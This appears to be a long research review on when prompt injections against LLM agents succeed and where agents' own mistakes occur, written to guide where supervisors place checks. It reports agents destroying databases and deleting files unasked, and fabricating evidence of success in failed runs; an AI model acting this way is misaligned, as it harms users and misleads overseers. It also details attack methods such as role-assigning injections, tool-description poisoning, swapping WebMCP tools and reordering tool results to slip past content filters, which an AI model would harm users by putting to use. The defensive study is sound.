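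Rashidi also varied the limit on the agent's turns, but the paper reports two conflicting sets of results. In the abstract and the results table, the limit made almost no difference. Attacks at the first call succeeded 60% of the time with a limit of three turns, 60% with five and 65% with seven. A figure summarising the design lists 10%, 65% and 65%, with a note that a three-turn limit blocks the attack. The first set is almost certainly right, because it matches the counts of successful trials elsewhere in the paper, and a three-turn limit could hardly block an attack that needs only two turns. The result applies only to short tasks, because a higher limit makes no difference to an agent that has already finished.

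The wording of the instruction had a large effect even at the same position. At the first call, a plain request succeeded in 5 of the 18 trials in which GPT-4o-mini encountered it, while one assigning the agent a new role succeeded in 15 of 19. Rashidi compared each wording only with the original wording and found no significant difference. The gap between the plain request and the new role would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004 over all 20 trials each), although these had the lowest and highest success rates of the four wordings.

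Rashidi recommends checking at least the first tool output because 12 of the 18 successes came at the first call. The per-task results suggest that an attacker who planted the instruction in every output would have succeeded in 15 of the 20 tasks, or in 5 if the supervisor always cleaned the first output. This large reduction depends on the tasks being so short that the agent often stopped after one call.

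### Later positions in longer runs

*ToolHazard* uses longer tasks, averaging about 16 steps. Its 87 tasks are set in 28 simulated software systems, such as hospital billing and railway booking. The researchers first recorded which text fields an agent read when nobody attacked it. They then planted the instruction in the field the agent reached first, the field it reached second, or a random one. Since the agent had read all of these fields in the attack-free run, failure to encounter the instruction should affect the results much less than in Rashidi's experiment. Instructions planted earlier still succeeded more often.

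This is better evidence for an early advantage, but other things changed along with the timing. The earliest field may belong to a different tool from the second and may hold a different kind of text. A language model wrote the instructions to suit each system, so the requested harm may also have varied. An earlier instruction also leaves the agent more steps to obey it. In a 16-step run, 14 steps remain after step 2, but only four remain after step 12. *ToolHazard* measures success by the final state of the software, so a delayed response counts as much as an immediate one.

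Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, controlled more of these factors. They studied tool poisoning, in which the attacker writes the description of a tool available to the agent. The description tells the agent to use the tool whenever a certain cue appears in its results. In a 20-round task, they put the cue in a single round and left the other rounds' contexts unchanged. They repeated this 20 times for each round from the second to the twentieth and recorded whether the agent used the malicious tool in that round. The cue therefore always reached the agent, and the task always had the same length.

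With a hand-written description, the attack's success rate fell steeply. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, did not respond to the planted instruction even at the start. The 72-billion-parameter version sometimes responded in early rounds but almost never did later. Loss of exposure to the instruction cannot explain this decline, so the model must have become less susceptible to it.

A follow-up test suggests that the model overlooked the cue in later rounds, rather than recognising an attack and resisting it. When Zhou and colleagues started Qwen-2.5-7B's reasoning with a few words that referred to the cue, success rose to about 90% across the rounds. Equally fluent words about something else did not consistently have this effect.

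The decline largely disappeared when the researchers used a computer search to strengthen the attack. They tested the stronger version on seven tasks of 6 to 10 rounds, with one run for each of 52 positions, and found no systematic decline in later rounds. They then ran five of the tasks 20 times per position with slight randomness. Even at its least effective position, the stronger attack succeeded in 65% to 80% of runs, depending on the task. In every task, the hand-written attack had at least one position where it never succeeded. These tasks were at most half as long as the 20-round one, so a decline might still appear later. Even so, the failure of simple attacks at late steps does not give a supervisor good reason to assume those steps are safe.

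The amount of other material in the context also made a difference. In one task, an attack prepared for an agent with three tools succeeded at 67% of positions when the agent had four tools, 33% when it had eight and none when it had 20. Preparing the attack with larger sets of tools restored much of its success. Later rounds also add material to the context, which may explain part of the apparent effect of timing.

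### Changing the tools during a session

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found a much sharper cut-off. WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer its functions directly to an agent as tools. Scripts running on the page can change the list of tools during a session. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks of about three tool calls each, such as sending a sales report or paying for a shopping cart. In one attack, a malicious tool replaces a legitimate one of the same name.

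| When the replacement happens | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | 100% |
| After it has fetched the list of tools, before its first decision | 0% |
| After its first decision, before the call goes out | 0% |
| After its first call | 0% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the replacement has to come before the first legitimate call. The deadline seems to be even earlier, because two of their three failed attempts also came before that call, probably because the agent keeps using the tool list it has already fetched. In their main experiment, however, a replacement triggered during the session succeeded in 94% of runs, so the exact deadline is unclear. The cut-off probably depends on whether the software exposes the agent to the malicious tool by putting it on the agent's list, and has little to do with the model's judgement.

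Another group of attacks leaves the legitimate tools alone and adds a malicious one with a misleading description. These became less effective gradually.

| When the misleading tool appears | Plain description | Long description | Combined methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent has any sensitive data | 82% | 38% | 68% |
| After it has sensitive data, before the final action | 62% | 12% | 55% |
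| Just before the final action | 28% | 0% | 30% |

This looks like falling susceptibility, but a shrinking number of opportunities could produce much of the same pattern. If an agent has m decisions left and gives in with the same probability p at each, the attack succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

Suppose the agent has three decisions left at the earliest point, two at the next and one at the last. With p = 0.30, the formula gives 66%, 51% and 30%, close to the 68%, 55% and 30% in the last column. For the plain description, p = 0.28 gives 63%, 48% and 28%, a decline about two-thirds as large as the one Lee and colleagues measured. The formula doesn't fit the long description, which never worked at the last point. So at least some of the advantage of planting an instruction early comes from its having more chances to work, and an agent may be no easier to divert at step 1 than at step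 3.

### Separating time from place

In most of these experiments, changing when an instruction arrived also changed its source. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, kept the wording fixed and varied the source. They built 30 long tasks in coding, office work and workplace applications, with 36 places where an instruction could appear. Their main figures measure susceptibility because they include only cases in which the agent had read the instruction.

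In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction 2.6 times as often when it appeared in a documentation file (a README or a to-do list) as when it appeared in a code or data file. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, because the agent behaves as if some parts of its surroundings deserve more trust than others. Compliance also depended heavily on the requested action. GPT-5.4 followed an instruction to list all the project's files 86% of the time when it came from a README and 19% when it came from a code file. It never followed an instruction to delete a sensitive system file, regardless of which of these sources contained the instruction.

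A persuasive source can be less dangerous than a weaker one if the agent rarely reads it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was highly susceptible to instructions in documentation files, though this estimate rests on few cases because it opened those files in less than 5% of its runs. It opened code and data files in 77% to 88% of runs.

Agents also tend to read documentation early. The coding prompts asked the agent to look over the project, including any documentation, before it began work, so a README's advantage could come from when it was read. Guo and colleagues tested this with one workplace task in which GPT-5.4 had to read four sources: the chat service Slack, the code-sharing site GitHub, a Confluence wiki page and a Jira ticket. They wrote a version of the task for each of the 24 possible reading orders. For every order, they planted instructions in each source in turn, covering five kinds of harm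 and three positions within the text, which made 1,440 runs.

| Order in which the agent read the source | Attack success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% | 4.4–10.4% |
| Second | 3.5% | 1.9–6.2% |
| Third | 5.4% | 3.4–8.7% |
| Fourth | 4.9% | 3.0–7.9% |

This experiment is the closest so far to a clean test of timing, and it shows no steady decline. The source of the instruction mattered somewhat more than its timing, with success rates of 6.9% for Slack, 5.8% for GitHub, 4.1% for Confluence and 1.4% for Jira. But the experiment used one task and one model, and success was rare throughout. The true rate for the first source could be twice the rate for the others, or no higher. The intervals for Slack and Jira overlap slightly, even though their rates are the furthest apart. The result rules out an effect as large as Rashidi's raw figures suggested, but a modest early advantage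 remains possible.

Guo and colleagues also found that longer tasks were harder to attack. In coding, planted instructions that the agent had read succeeded 23.8% of the time in single tasks, 12.2% in combinations of two or three tasks and 10.7% in combinations of four or five. Mixing tasks of different lengths can therefore make timing seem to matter when it doesn't, much as mixing easy and hard tasks does in Zhao's example. If half of all tasks are short and half are long, and attacks succeed 23.8% of the time at every step of the short tasks and 10.7% at every step of the long ones, the average success rate is about 17% at early steps but 10.7% at late steps, which only long tasks have. Rashidi's results for later tool calls have the same problem, because only longer tasks reach those calls.

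Guo and colleagues tested whether the most dangerous sources can be identified in advance. They asked GPT-5.4 to pick the best place for a fixed instruction and compared its choices with a simple ranking of sources by how often earlier attacks had succeeded there. In the office tasks, the instruction worked 53% of the time in the ranking's first choice and 42% of the time in GPT-5.4's. Neither method was consistently better across all three kinds of task. A supervisor with records of earlier attacks might therefore do as well with a list of risky sources as with a model's judgement, at least for agents similar to those in the records.

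### When later material has more influence

Within a single document or tool result, planted instructions usually succeed most often when they come last. For GPT-4o in the office tasks, instructions at the end of a text succeeded 51.2% of the time, compared with 39.5% at the start. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 5.7% at the end and 2.3% at the start in the workplace applications, but nearly equal in coding (13.0% and 12.6%). In *ToolHazard*, instructions in later fields of a tool's output also worked better. Guo and colleagues suggest a recency effect, in which text has more influence when it is closer to the agent's next action.

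Moafi and Vashagh (2026) showed in *ChronosAttack* that the order in which an agent reads tool results can change its decision, even when nobody plants an instruction. Some agents request several results at once and read each one as it arrives. Someone who can slow down a tool can therefore change the reading order without altering any content, so a check for suspicious text will find nothing.

In one of Moafi and Vashagh's tasks, the agent had to choose one of three tree-planting programmes after reading reports on equity, heat reduction, tree survival and cost. The equity report favoured one programme. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, chose that programme in all 30 trials when the equity report came last, but never when it came first. The reports were identical in both conditions, and the agent had been told not to treat the order of arrival as a sign of importance.

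All four models tested on this task were sensitive to order, but the orders that steered them differed. An attacker who could try different orders found one that steered a model the preset order had not. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiments measure influence, not error. Moafi and Vashagh replayed stored results in the chosen order rather than interfering with live tools. The agent recorded a provisional choice after every report, which may have affected how it used later ones.

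The advantage of early instructions in the other experiments is therefore not a general rule about how models weigh text. A model that reads several items before deciding may give the most weight to the last one, while an agent that can act after every item gives an early instruction more chances to work. Both effects can occur in the same run, and which is stronger probably depends on how often the agent acts between readings.

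### The delay between reading and deviating

An agent may obey an instruction at once or several steps after reading it. In a successful attack that Rashidi describes in detail, GPT-4o-mini read the instruction and sent the email in its next call. Other experiments don't record the delay. Zhou and colleagues count a deviation only in the round where the cue appears, so they would miss a delayed response. Lee and colleagues count a malicious call at any point in the run, which gives instructions that arrive early more time to work.

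The period over which a study counts deviations can change its results considerably. In the earlier example, where agents have a constant 0.30 probability of deviating at each decision, 30% deviate at the first opportunity and 66% by the third. A study that counts only immediate deviations would report 30% wherever the instruction appears in the run, while one that counts all deviations up to the end would report a decline from 66% to 30% as the instruction appears later.

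A long delay is possible because the agent usually doesn't reject the instruction. Guo and colleagues found that in failed attacks where the agent had read the instruction, GPT-4o ignored it in 81.3% of cases, tried and failed to carry it out in 18.0%, and explicitly refused in 0.7%. GPT-5.4 refused in 33.2% and ignored it in the rest. An ignored instruction stays in the context, where it could still influence a later step. Zhou and colleagues also mention an attack that plants text in an agent's memory or saved skills, where it has no effect until a later request activates it.

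A supervisor needs different checks for the step at which the agent reads the instruction and the step at which it does harm. Filtering a tool's output can stop an attack when the agent reads the instruction. Checking outgoing emails or payments works when the agent acts, however long ago it read the instruction. Lee and colleagues tested a defence of the second kind, which restricted the data that tools from outside sources could receive. Agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

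### What a clean timing experiment would need

The design of Guo and colleagues is a good starting point. An agent must read the same documents in every run, in an order the experimenter shuffles, and one document contains an instruction with fixed wording. Each kind of source appears equally often at each position, and the instruction always sits at the same place within its document. The experimenter records whether the agent read the instruction and reports exposure separately from susceptibility.

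These experiments also need to control for recency. If an agent reads four documents before acting, an instruction in the first document is also the furthest from the action, so the experiment can't separate the effect of appearing early from the effect of being distant. Researchers can address this by requiring an action after every document, or by adding harmless text so that the same amount of text always separates the instruction from the next decision.

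Task length is harder to deal with, because the steps before the instruction and the steps after it add up to the length of the run:

steps before + steps after = total length

Experimenters cannot place a planted instruction later in a task without either leaving fewer steps after it or making the task longer. They can, however, count only the deviations that occur within a fixed number of steps after the agent reads the instruction, and repeat the test with tasks of several lengths.

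Such an experiment also needs far more trials than most of the existing ones. It needs about 95 trials per position in which the agent reads the instruction to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in susceptibility from 60% to 40%. Rashidi had 18 at the first call and 7 at the second. Experiments need even more trials when attacks rarely succeed, with about 430 per position to detect a difference between 5% and 10%.

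This is even harder with newer models. GPT-5.6 followed Guo and colleagues' fixed instruction in 0.6% of the coding cases where it read the instruction, and Claude Opus 5 never did. At a rate of 0.6%, detecting even a doubling would take almost 4,000 trials per position. Stronger instructions would reduce that number. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write stronger ones, and its attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of 30 test cases where three standard wordings had always failed. But an experiment that relies on such instructions measures how timing affects one particular attack, and Zhou and colleagues' results show that timing can affect another attack on the same agent differently.

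## Where readers of recorded runs place the first mistake

Agents also go wrong when nobody plants an instruction. Researchers study when this happens by reading the records of finished runs and marking the step where each one went wrong. Nothing disturbs the agent in these studies, so they can't measure exposure or susceptibility. They show where an agent's own mistakes occur, and so whether a supervisor could reserve checks for those steps.

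Readers look either for the first mistake, which is the earliest step that looks wrong, or for the decisive step, which is the earliest one whose correction, in their judgement, would have saved the run. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 49-step run in which the two differ. A customer of a simulated airline wanted to change a booking and had $200 to spend. At step 9 the agent ignored the customer's preferred flight times, but it found a suitable flight anyway. At step 13 it left a $30 insurance fee out of its sums. At step 25 it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, although the airline's rules require the same class on every flight in a booking. The payments then failed repeatedly until the agent gave up. Human readers marked step 25 as decisive, 16 steps after the first mistake.

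*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that many later studies build on. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and each record names the agent responsible, the decisive step and the reason for the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that readers usually only imagine the corrected step. Only restarting the agent can test whether the marked step caused the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marks every step that contributed to the failure rather than a single one, including each time an agent repeats a query that has already failed.

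### Traverse and its labelling rules

Rahman and colleagues built the Traverse benchmark from the 2,518 runs described earlier, of which 1,851 were on terminal tasks, 565 on software repair and 102 on biological data analysis. Under their rules, a step is a mistake if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to a decision that changes the state of the task, so reading a file doesn't count. The decision must be wrong given what the agent knew at the time. It must also lead away from every path that could still solve the task.

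Two readers independently looked for the first mistake in each run. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it occurred in. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A third reader settled disagreements, and the researchers discarded the few runs that remained unresolved.

The 30.5% recovery rate shows that agents can recover from a first mistake in Traverse, even though the third condition, taken literally, makes recovery impossible. The published counts imply the following breakdown.

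| | Solved | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mistake marked | 343 | 779 | 69% |
| No mistake marked | 808 | 588 | 42% |

The 588 failures without a marked mistake are 43% of all failures. Rahman and colleagues describe them as failures that build up gradually. Some may instead contain mistakes that the readers missed, since the readers had labelled every step as correct in the terminal and software runs. Either way, a supervisor who caught every first mistake the readers marked would still miss these failures.

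The difference between 69% and 42% also combines different results for different kinds of task. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that terminal runs failed about 81% of the time with a marked mistake and 50% without one. In software repair, the rates were about 28% with a marked mistake and 24% without, so a first mistake there barely predicted failure.

### Early mistakes and constant risk

First mistakes in Traverse are spread over many positions, so a judge who always guessed the same step would do badly. The median position was step 14 in software repair, where the median run had 23 steps, and step 7 in terminal tasks, where it had 24. In biological data analysis, the median position was between steps 2 and 3, and the median run length was 9.5 steps.

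In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents, with a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error also came at a median of step 7. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because both teams drew on the same public collection of terminal runs.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that decisive errors come surprisingly early, but first mistakes would cluster near the start even if every step were equally risky, because fewer runs reach the later steps without one. With a constant risk h at each step, the mean position of the first mistake is 1/h and the median is about 0.69 times the mean, so comparing the observed median and mean gives a rough test of whether the risk is constant.

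| Runs | Mean position | Median position | Median under constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, Rahman and colleagues | 17.8 | 14 | 12.3 |
| Terminal tasks, Rahman and colleagues | 12.4 | 7 | 8.6 |
| Biological data, Rahman and colleagues | 6.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Terminal tasks, Zhao and colleagues | 11.9 | 7 | 8.3 |

The terminal results are close to what a constant risk of about 8% per step would produce. The mistakes come slightly earlier, which a mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain. Mistakes in software repair come slightly later than the formula predicts, perhaps because the runs end before the latest mistakes would occur. The software figures are also less certain, since Rahman and colleagues put the number of runs with a first mistake at 306 in one place and 259 in another. The biological runs suggest a higher risk at the start, but only 38 of them contained a mistake.

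Other collections show different patterns. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) marked the decisive steps in 220 failed runs by three systems, in a benchmark called TraceElephant. These steps were heavily concentrated near the start in Magentic-One, where an orchestrator plans the work and assigns it to a fixed team of agents, and in SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. They were spread out in Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task.

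The decisive steps are concentrated early even though the labelling rule favours later ones. Chen and colleagues mark the point where failure becomes inevitable, so if one agent invents a fact and the agent assigned to check it misses the error, the decisive step is the failed check. They attribute the early concentration to the orchestrator's first plans, but this can explain only part of it, because orchestrators and planners were responsible for just 18% to 29% of failures. Agents that browsed the web, edited code or did other concrete work caused about half. Agreement on which step was decisive was moderate, at 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa.

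Qi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 486 failed runs, 400 from simulated customer service and 86 from software repair. Decisive steps often fell in the middle of the run or later. These agents spend a long time questioning the customer or exploring the code before they commit to anything, so they make few important decisions early on. Agreement between readers was very high for customer service (0.91) and lower for software (0.67). Even the software figure overstates agreement, because the researchers had dropped 24 of the original 110 runs in which no two of the three readers chose the same step.

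In software repair runs, the decisive step comes early in TraceElephant and later in Qi and colleagues' collection. TraceElephant has only 44 of these runs, and the other collection uses different agents on much longer tasks, averaging 120 steps. A supervisor could not safely use a schedule of checks based on one collection for the other.

### What happens after a mistake

Mistakes tend to cluster, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error makes the next far more likely. In software repair, they found that an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

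Part of the contrast could come from differences between runs. Suppose the error rate is 50% at every step in a tenth of runs and 1% in the rest, and steps don't affect each other. Pooling these runs gives an error rate of 3.6% after a correct step and 42.5% after a wrong one, almost exactly the pattern in software repair. A wrong step would then be a sign that the agent is struggling with the whole task, and correcting that one step would help little. A supervisor should check more closely after a mistake whether it causes later mistakes or only signals that they are likely.

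Other labels also suggest that at least some errors lead to later ones. Model judges read each run and classified its mistakes as fresh or as consequences of earlier ones. The share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 46% in the middle and 39% in the last. Two judges agreed moderately well on which mistakes were fresh (kappa 0.64). Because the total number of mistakes rises over a run, the number of fresh ones may not fall. If the last third contains one and a half times as many mistakes as the first, it contains about as many fresh ones.

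Recovery depends heavily on feedback from the environment. After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of software repair tasks but only 19% of terminal tasks. In software repair, a failing test or an error message exposes many mistakes. Noticing the mistake made little difference in either domain. Agents solved 76% of software repair tasks whether or not their reasoning acknowledged the mistake, and they solved 18% of terminal tasks when it did and 16% when it did not. Alerting an agent to a mistake may therefore achieve little unless the alert also provides a way to check the repair.

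Zhao and colleagues tried to measure how long a mistake stays repairable. They marked three points: the decisive error, the lock-in point after which they saw no successful correction, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median positions were around steps 7, 12 and 16. In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into a project folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it was committed to building a website in the wrong folder, but no error appeared until step 23.

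There was usually little time for repair. The median gap between error and lock-in was one step, much shorter than the gap between the median error step and the median lock-in step. There was no gap in 39% of the runs, while in 239 runs it was longer than ten steps. A supervisor who checks every tenth step would usually be too late to help before lock-in. However, readers placed lock-in with hindsight, and every failed run has some step after which nothing goes right. An agent restarted after that step might still recover.

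Claude Opus 4.6 also drafted the labels in this study, and two people then reviewed and finalised them. Their agreement on the three positions was at least 0.94, on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. Since both people started from the same draft, that figure probably overstates how well they would agree without it.

Many mistakes need no intervention because the agent later fixes them. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. In Traverse, only 23% of solved terminal runs contained a marked mistake. Much of this difference must come from the rules for what counts as a mistake, because the two sets of runs overlap. In a sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted 331 errors besides the decisive ones, and the agent later repaired 62% of them. If a supervisor stopped an agent at every error, most of the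 interventions would be for errors the agent was going to fix.

### Clock position, task stage and kind of decision

Robots provide the clearest test of whether failures follow the stages of a task. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight coding agents control simulated robots and divided 427 tasks into stages. Putting a tomato into a closed fridge, for example, has three stages: opening the door, getting the tomato inside and shutting the door. Coding agents then labelled the stage at which each attempt failed. If there was an irreversible event, such as a fall, they chose the stage where it happened. Otherwise, they chose the stage of the earliest mistake that the agent controlling the robot didn't correct.

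For each task, the researchers took every pair of failed attempts by different agents and measured how often both failed at the same stage. For the three strongest agents, the average over 217 tasks was 56%, compared with 31% expected by chance. They calculated the chance figure by drawing stages at random, weighted by how often failures on other tasks occurred at the same relative position. This accounts for a general tendency to fail early, so something about the particular stage makes it difficult for different agents.

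One task was to catch a thrown ball in a cup twice. Seven of the eight agents made the first catch but failed at the second, in different ways. In another task, the robot had to put three batteries into a bin. The three strongest agents delivered the first battery but tipped the robot over on the way to the second, while four of the five weaker agents failed at the first battery. So which stage is hardest depends partly on how capable the agent is.

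Position in the task still mattered. Among tasks where one stage had more failures than any other, that stage was the first in 65% of cases. But every attempt has to pass the first stage and many never reach the third, so this count has the same problem as the early medians. Another analysis avoided the problem by dividing the failures at each stage by the number of attempts that reached it. Stages that changed a material, such as wiping a surface, failed 66% of the time, stages that moved the robot's body failed 45% of the time, and stages that involved opening doors or working other mechanisms failed 20% of the time. Even these rates don't separate the effect of the kind of action from the effects of the robot and the set of tasks in which it occurs.

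This evidence supports planning checks around stages rather than step numbers, at least when many agents perform the same task. A supervisor could learn from earlier failures that the second catch is difficult and watch it closely, whether it comes at step 12 or step 40. With a new task, there are no earlier failures to learn from. The evidence is also limited because wiping and walking have no direct counterpart in office work, and each agent attempted each test only once.

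Researchers studying software and terminal agents have mostly classified mistakes by the kind of decision that went wrong. In Traverse, reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Many invalid commands thus result from an earlier wrong belief. Zhao and colleagues traced 31% of decisive errors to an assumption that the agent never checked. In one of their examples, an agent saw that the program "sudo" was missing and wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder.

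These shares show which mistakes to look for but not which moments are risky. Reasoning errors could be common simply because agents reason at almost every step. A supervisor needs to know what fraction of each kind of decision goes wrong, but neither study counted the unchecked assumptions that turned out to be true. A few kinds of mistake do become more or less common as a run goes on. In Traverse, problems with tools and setup fell from 14% of mistakes in the first third of a run to about 3% in the last third, while declaring the task finished too soon and failing to verify the work became noticeable only near the end.

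### Which checks would have reached the error

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of check could have caught each error in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run, a language model recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, then traced how the error spread.

| Phase in which the fault entered | Runs |
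|---|---|
| Setting up the task | 13 |
| Planning | 24 |
| Carrying out an action | 34 |
| Interpreting a result | 10 |
| Verifying | 9 |
| Recovering or finishing | 5 |

In the Who&When runs, the median fault appeared 18% of the way through. This is early partly because the rule selects the earliest fault in each run. The selected fault was at the step humans labeled decisive in 40 of the 88 runs, before it in 37 and after it in 11. When the fault came earlier, the plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent acted on it at the step people marked as decisive.

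The phase in which faults began depended on the system's design. In Captain-Agent, 20% of faults began while the manager was setting up the task, often because it gave its team a garbled version of the question, whereas no Magentic-One faults began at that stage. Checking the agents' instructions before they start would therefore be valuable in Captain-Agent but almost useless in Magentic-One.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 32 of those 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the mistake was made, and in the other 36 it appeared later. The best time to check may therefore be after the mistake, when a new result first conflicts with the agent's assumptions. A supervisor can notice that conflict without having identified the original mistake.

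Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who reads the neglected evidence would have addressed 74% of the errors. Fixing the task's requirements at the start would have addressed 67%, checking beliefs against the environment 43%, and a rule for stopping when the agent makes no progress 40%. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the problem lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

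These are one model's opinions about recorded runs, and nobody ran the agents with the checks in place. A reviewer with access to the right evidence may also fail to understand it. In 19 runs, one of the agents explicitly acknowledged the contradicting evidence and carried on as before.

The study also found a flaw in Who&When. In 26 of its 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, the failure is labeled as the fault of an agent other than the orchestrator. Some of these runs might have failed anyway because of an earlier mistake, but that can't be confirmed from the labels.

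### When harmful actions occur

The most damaging steps may not be the ones that make the task fail. Rahman and colleagues had model judges search all of their runs, including the solved ones, for unsafe actions. The main judge found 65, none of them necessary for the task. In 19 the agent overwrote files, in 17 it deleted data, and in 13 it destroyed databases. Three-quarters of the 65 were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk.

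Many of these actions came late in long runs, when agents were running short of space or other resources and cleared things away to keep going. Rahman and colleagues don't fully break the actions down by step, so this is weaker evidence about timing than their counts of first mistakes. Still, it suggests that harm and task failure could peak at different times. A supervisor who focused on the early planning steps of terminal tasks might miss the deletion at step 80.

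The labels for ordinary mistakes are a poor substitute for a separate safety check. Readers had marked 54% of the unsafe steps as correct, presumably because a step like deleting a large folder can be a sensible way to finish a task when the disk is full. It is uncertain how often solved runs include an irreversible, destructive action, since one judge found 3 such runs and the other found 14, out of more than a thousand.

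False reports of success also tend to come late. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. By then a check can no longer save the task, but it can stop the user from relying on a false result. To catch these reports, a supervisor should keep at least one check for the end of the run. Reading only the last step is not enough, because in Traverse about 84% of failed terminal and software runs ended on a step that looked correct.

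### How well models find the first mistake

People cannot read every run, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. Rahman and colleagues gave six models complete runs that contained mistakes and asked each model to name the step where the first one occurred.

| Exact matches with the human label | Software repair | Terminal tasks | Biological data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
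| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |

None of these is a current frontier model. They often placed the mistake close to the step that humans had labeled. GPT-5.5 was within three steps in 49% of software runs, which could be enough for a supervisor who reads the steps around the suspected one. Deciding whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but the models had opposite biases. In software repair, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty runs, though about two in five of its alarms were false, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the faulty runs.

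Early mistakes can be the hardest to find. Chen and colleagues report that a model identified the decisive step in Magentic-One runs 8% of the time when that step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Most decisive steps in that system come early, so the model was least accurate where most of them occur. Showing the model everything each agent had read, as well as what it wrote, raised accuracy across all three systems from 17% to 30%, and letting the model re-run parts of the task raised it to 33%.

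Hindsight also makes the first mistake much easier to place. When Qi and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which software tests had failed and what the task required, its choice of the first mistake matched the final human label in 56% of runs. When it had only the record and knew that the run had failed, it matched in 10%. Some of that difference arises because the human readers saw the model's informed answer before choosing their own. A supervisor in the middle of a run has no failed tests to work from and doesn't know whether the run will fail, so real-time accuracy could be lower still.

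Training on human labels seems to help. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to label every step as correct or wrong. They first fine-tuned it on explanations written by a larger model that had seen the human labels. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward for runs that contain a mistake:

reward = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if Scout says the run contains a mistake, otherwise 0)

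R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout labels as correct, and R_i is the share of wrong steps that it labels as wrong. Multiplying the two gives a step-label score of zero to a model that labels every step as correct, whereas averaging them would give it half the maximum.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger models, and that it could also locate them in biological data analysis, which it had not trained on. They also used it to choose the best of several finished attempts at each task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a gain of seven or eight tasks out of 89, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of 500 software repairs. Scout might choose well between finished attempts even if it could not recognise a mistake in time to stop it.

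Zhao and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can recognize a failing run in time. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the first part of a run and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time. It caught 18% of locked-in runs when it knew only the task's name and 29% when it also knew the main requirements. At best, it flagged 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

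## Restart experiments that measure where success was lost

Shen and colleagues used restarts to estimate the success probability V throughout a coding agent's failed runs. They could then compare the drops in V with the steps that readers had marked as the first mistake.

### Building a success curve

The main agent was Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It made eight attempts at each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check the repair. Each attempt was limited to 100 steps, and 68% of attempts succeeded.

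The researchers studied only tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of its eight attempts, since V has little room to fall on a task the agent almost never solves. The 21 tasks that qualified produced 84 of the agent's roughly 380 failures. Another 224 came from 28 tasks that it never solved. So in most of its failures, the agent probably had no chance of success from the start, and it makes little sense to look for the moment when it lost the task.

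The researchers replayed the recorded commands from the 64 selected runs. In 17 runs, the outputs or changed files did not match the record, usually because a command had printed something random. The researchers dropped those runs, leaving 47.

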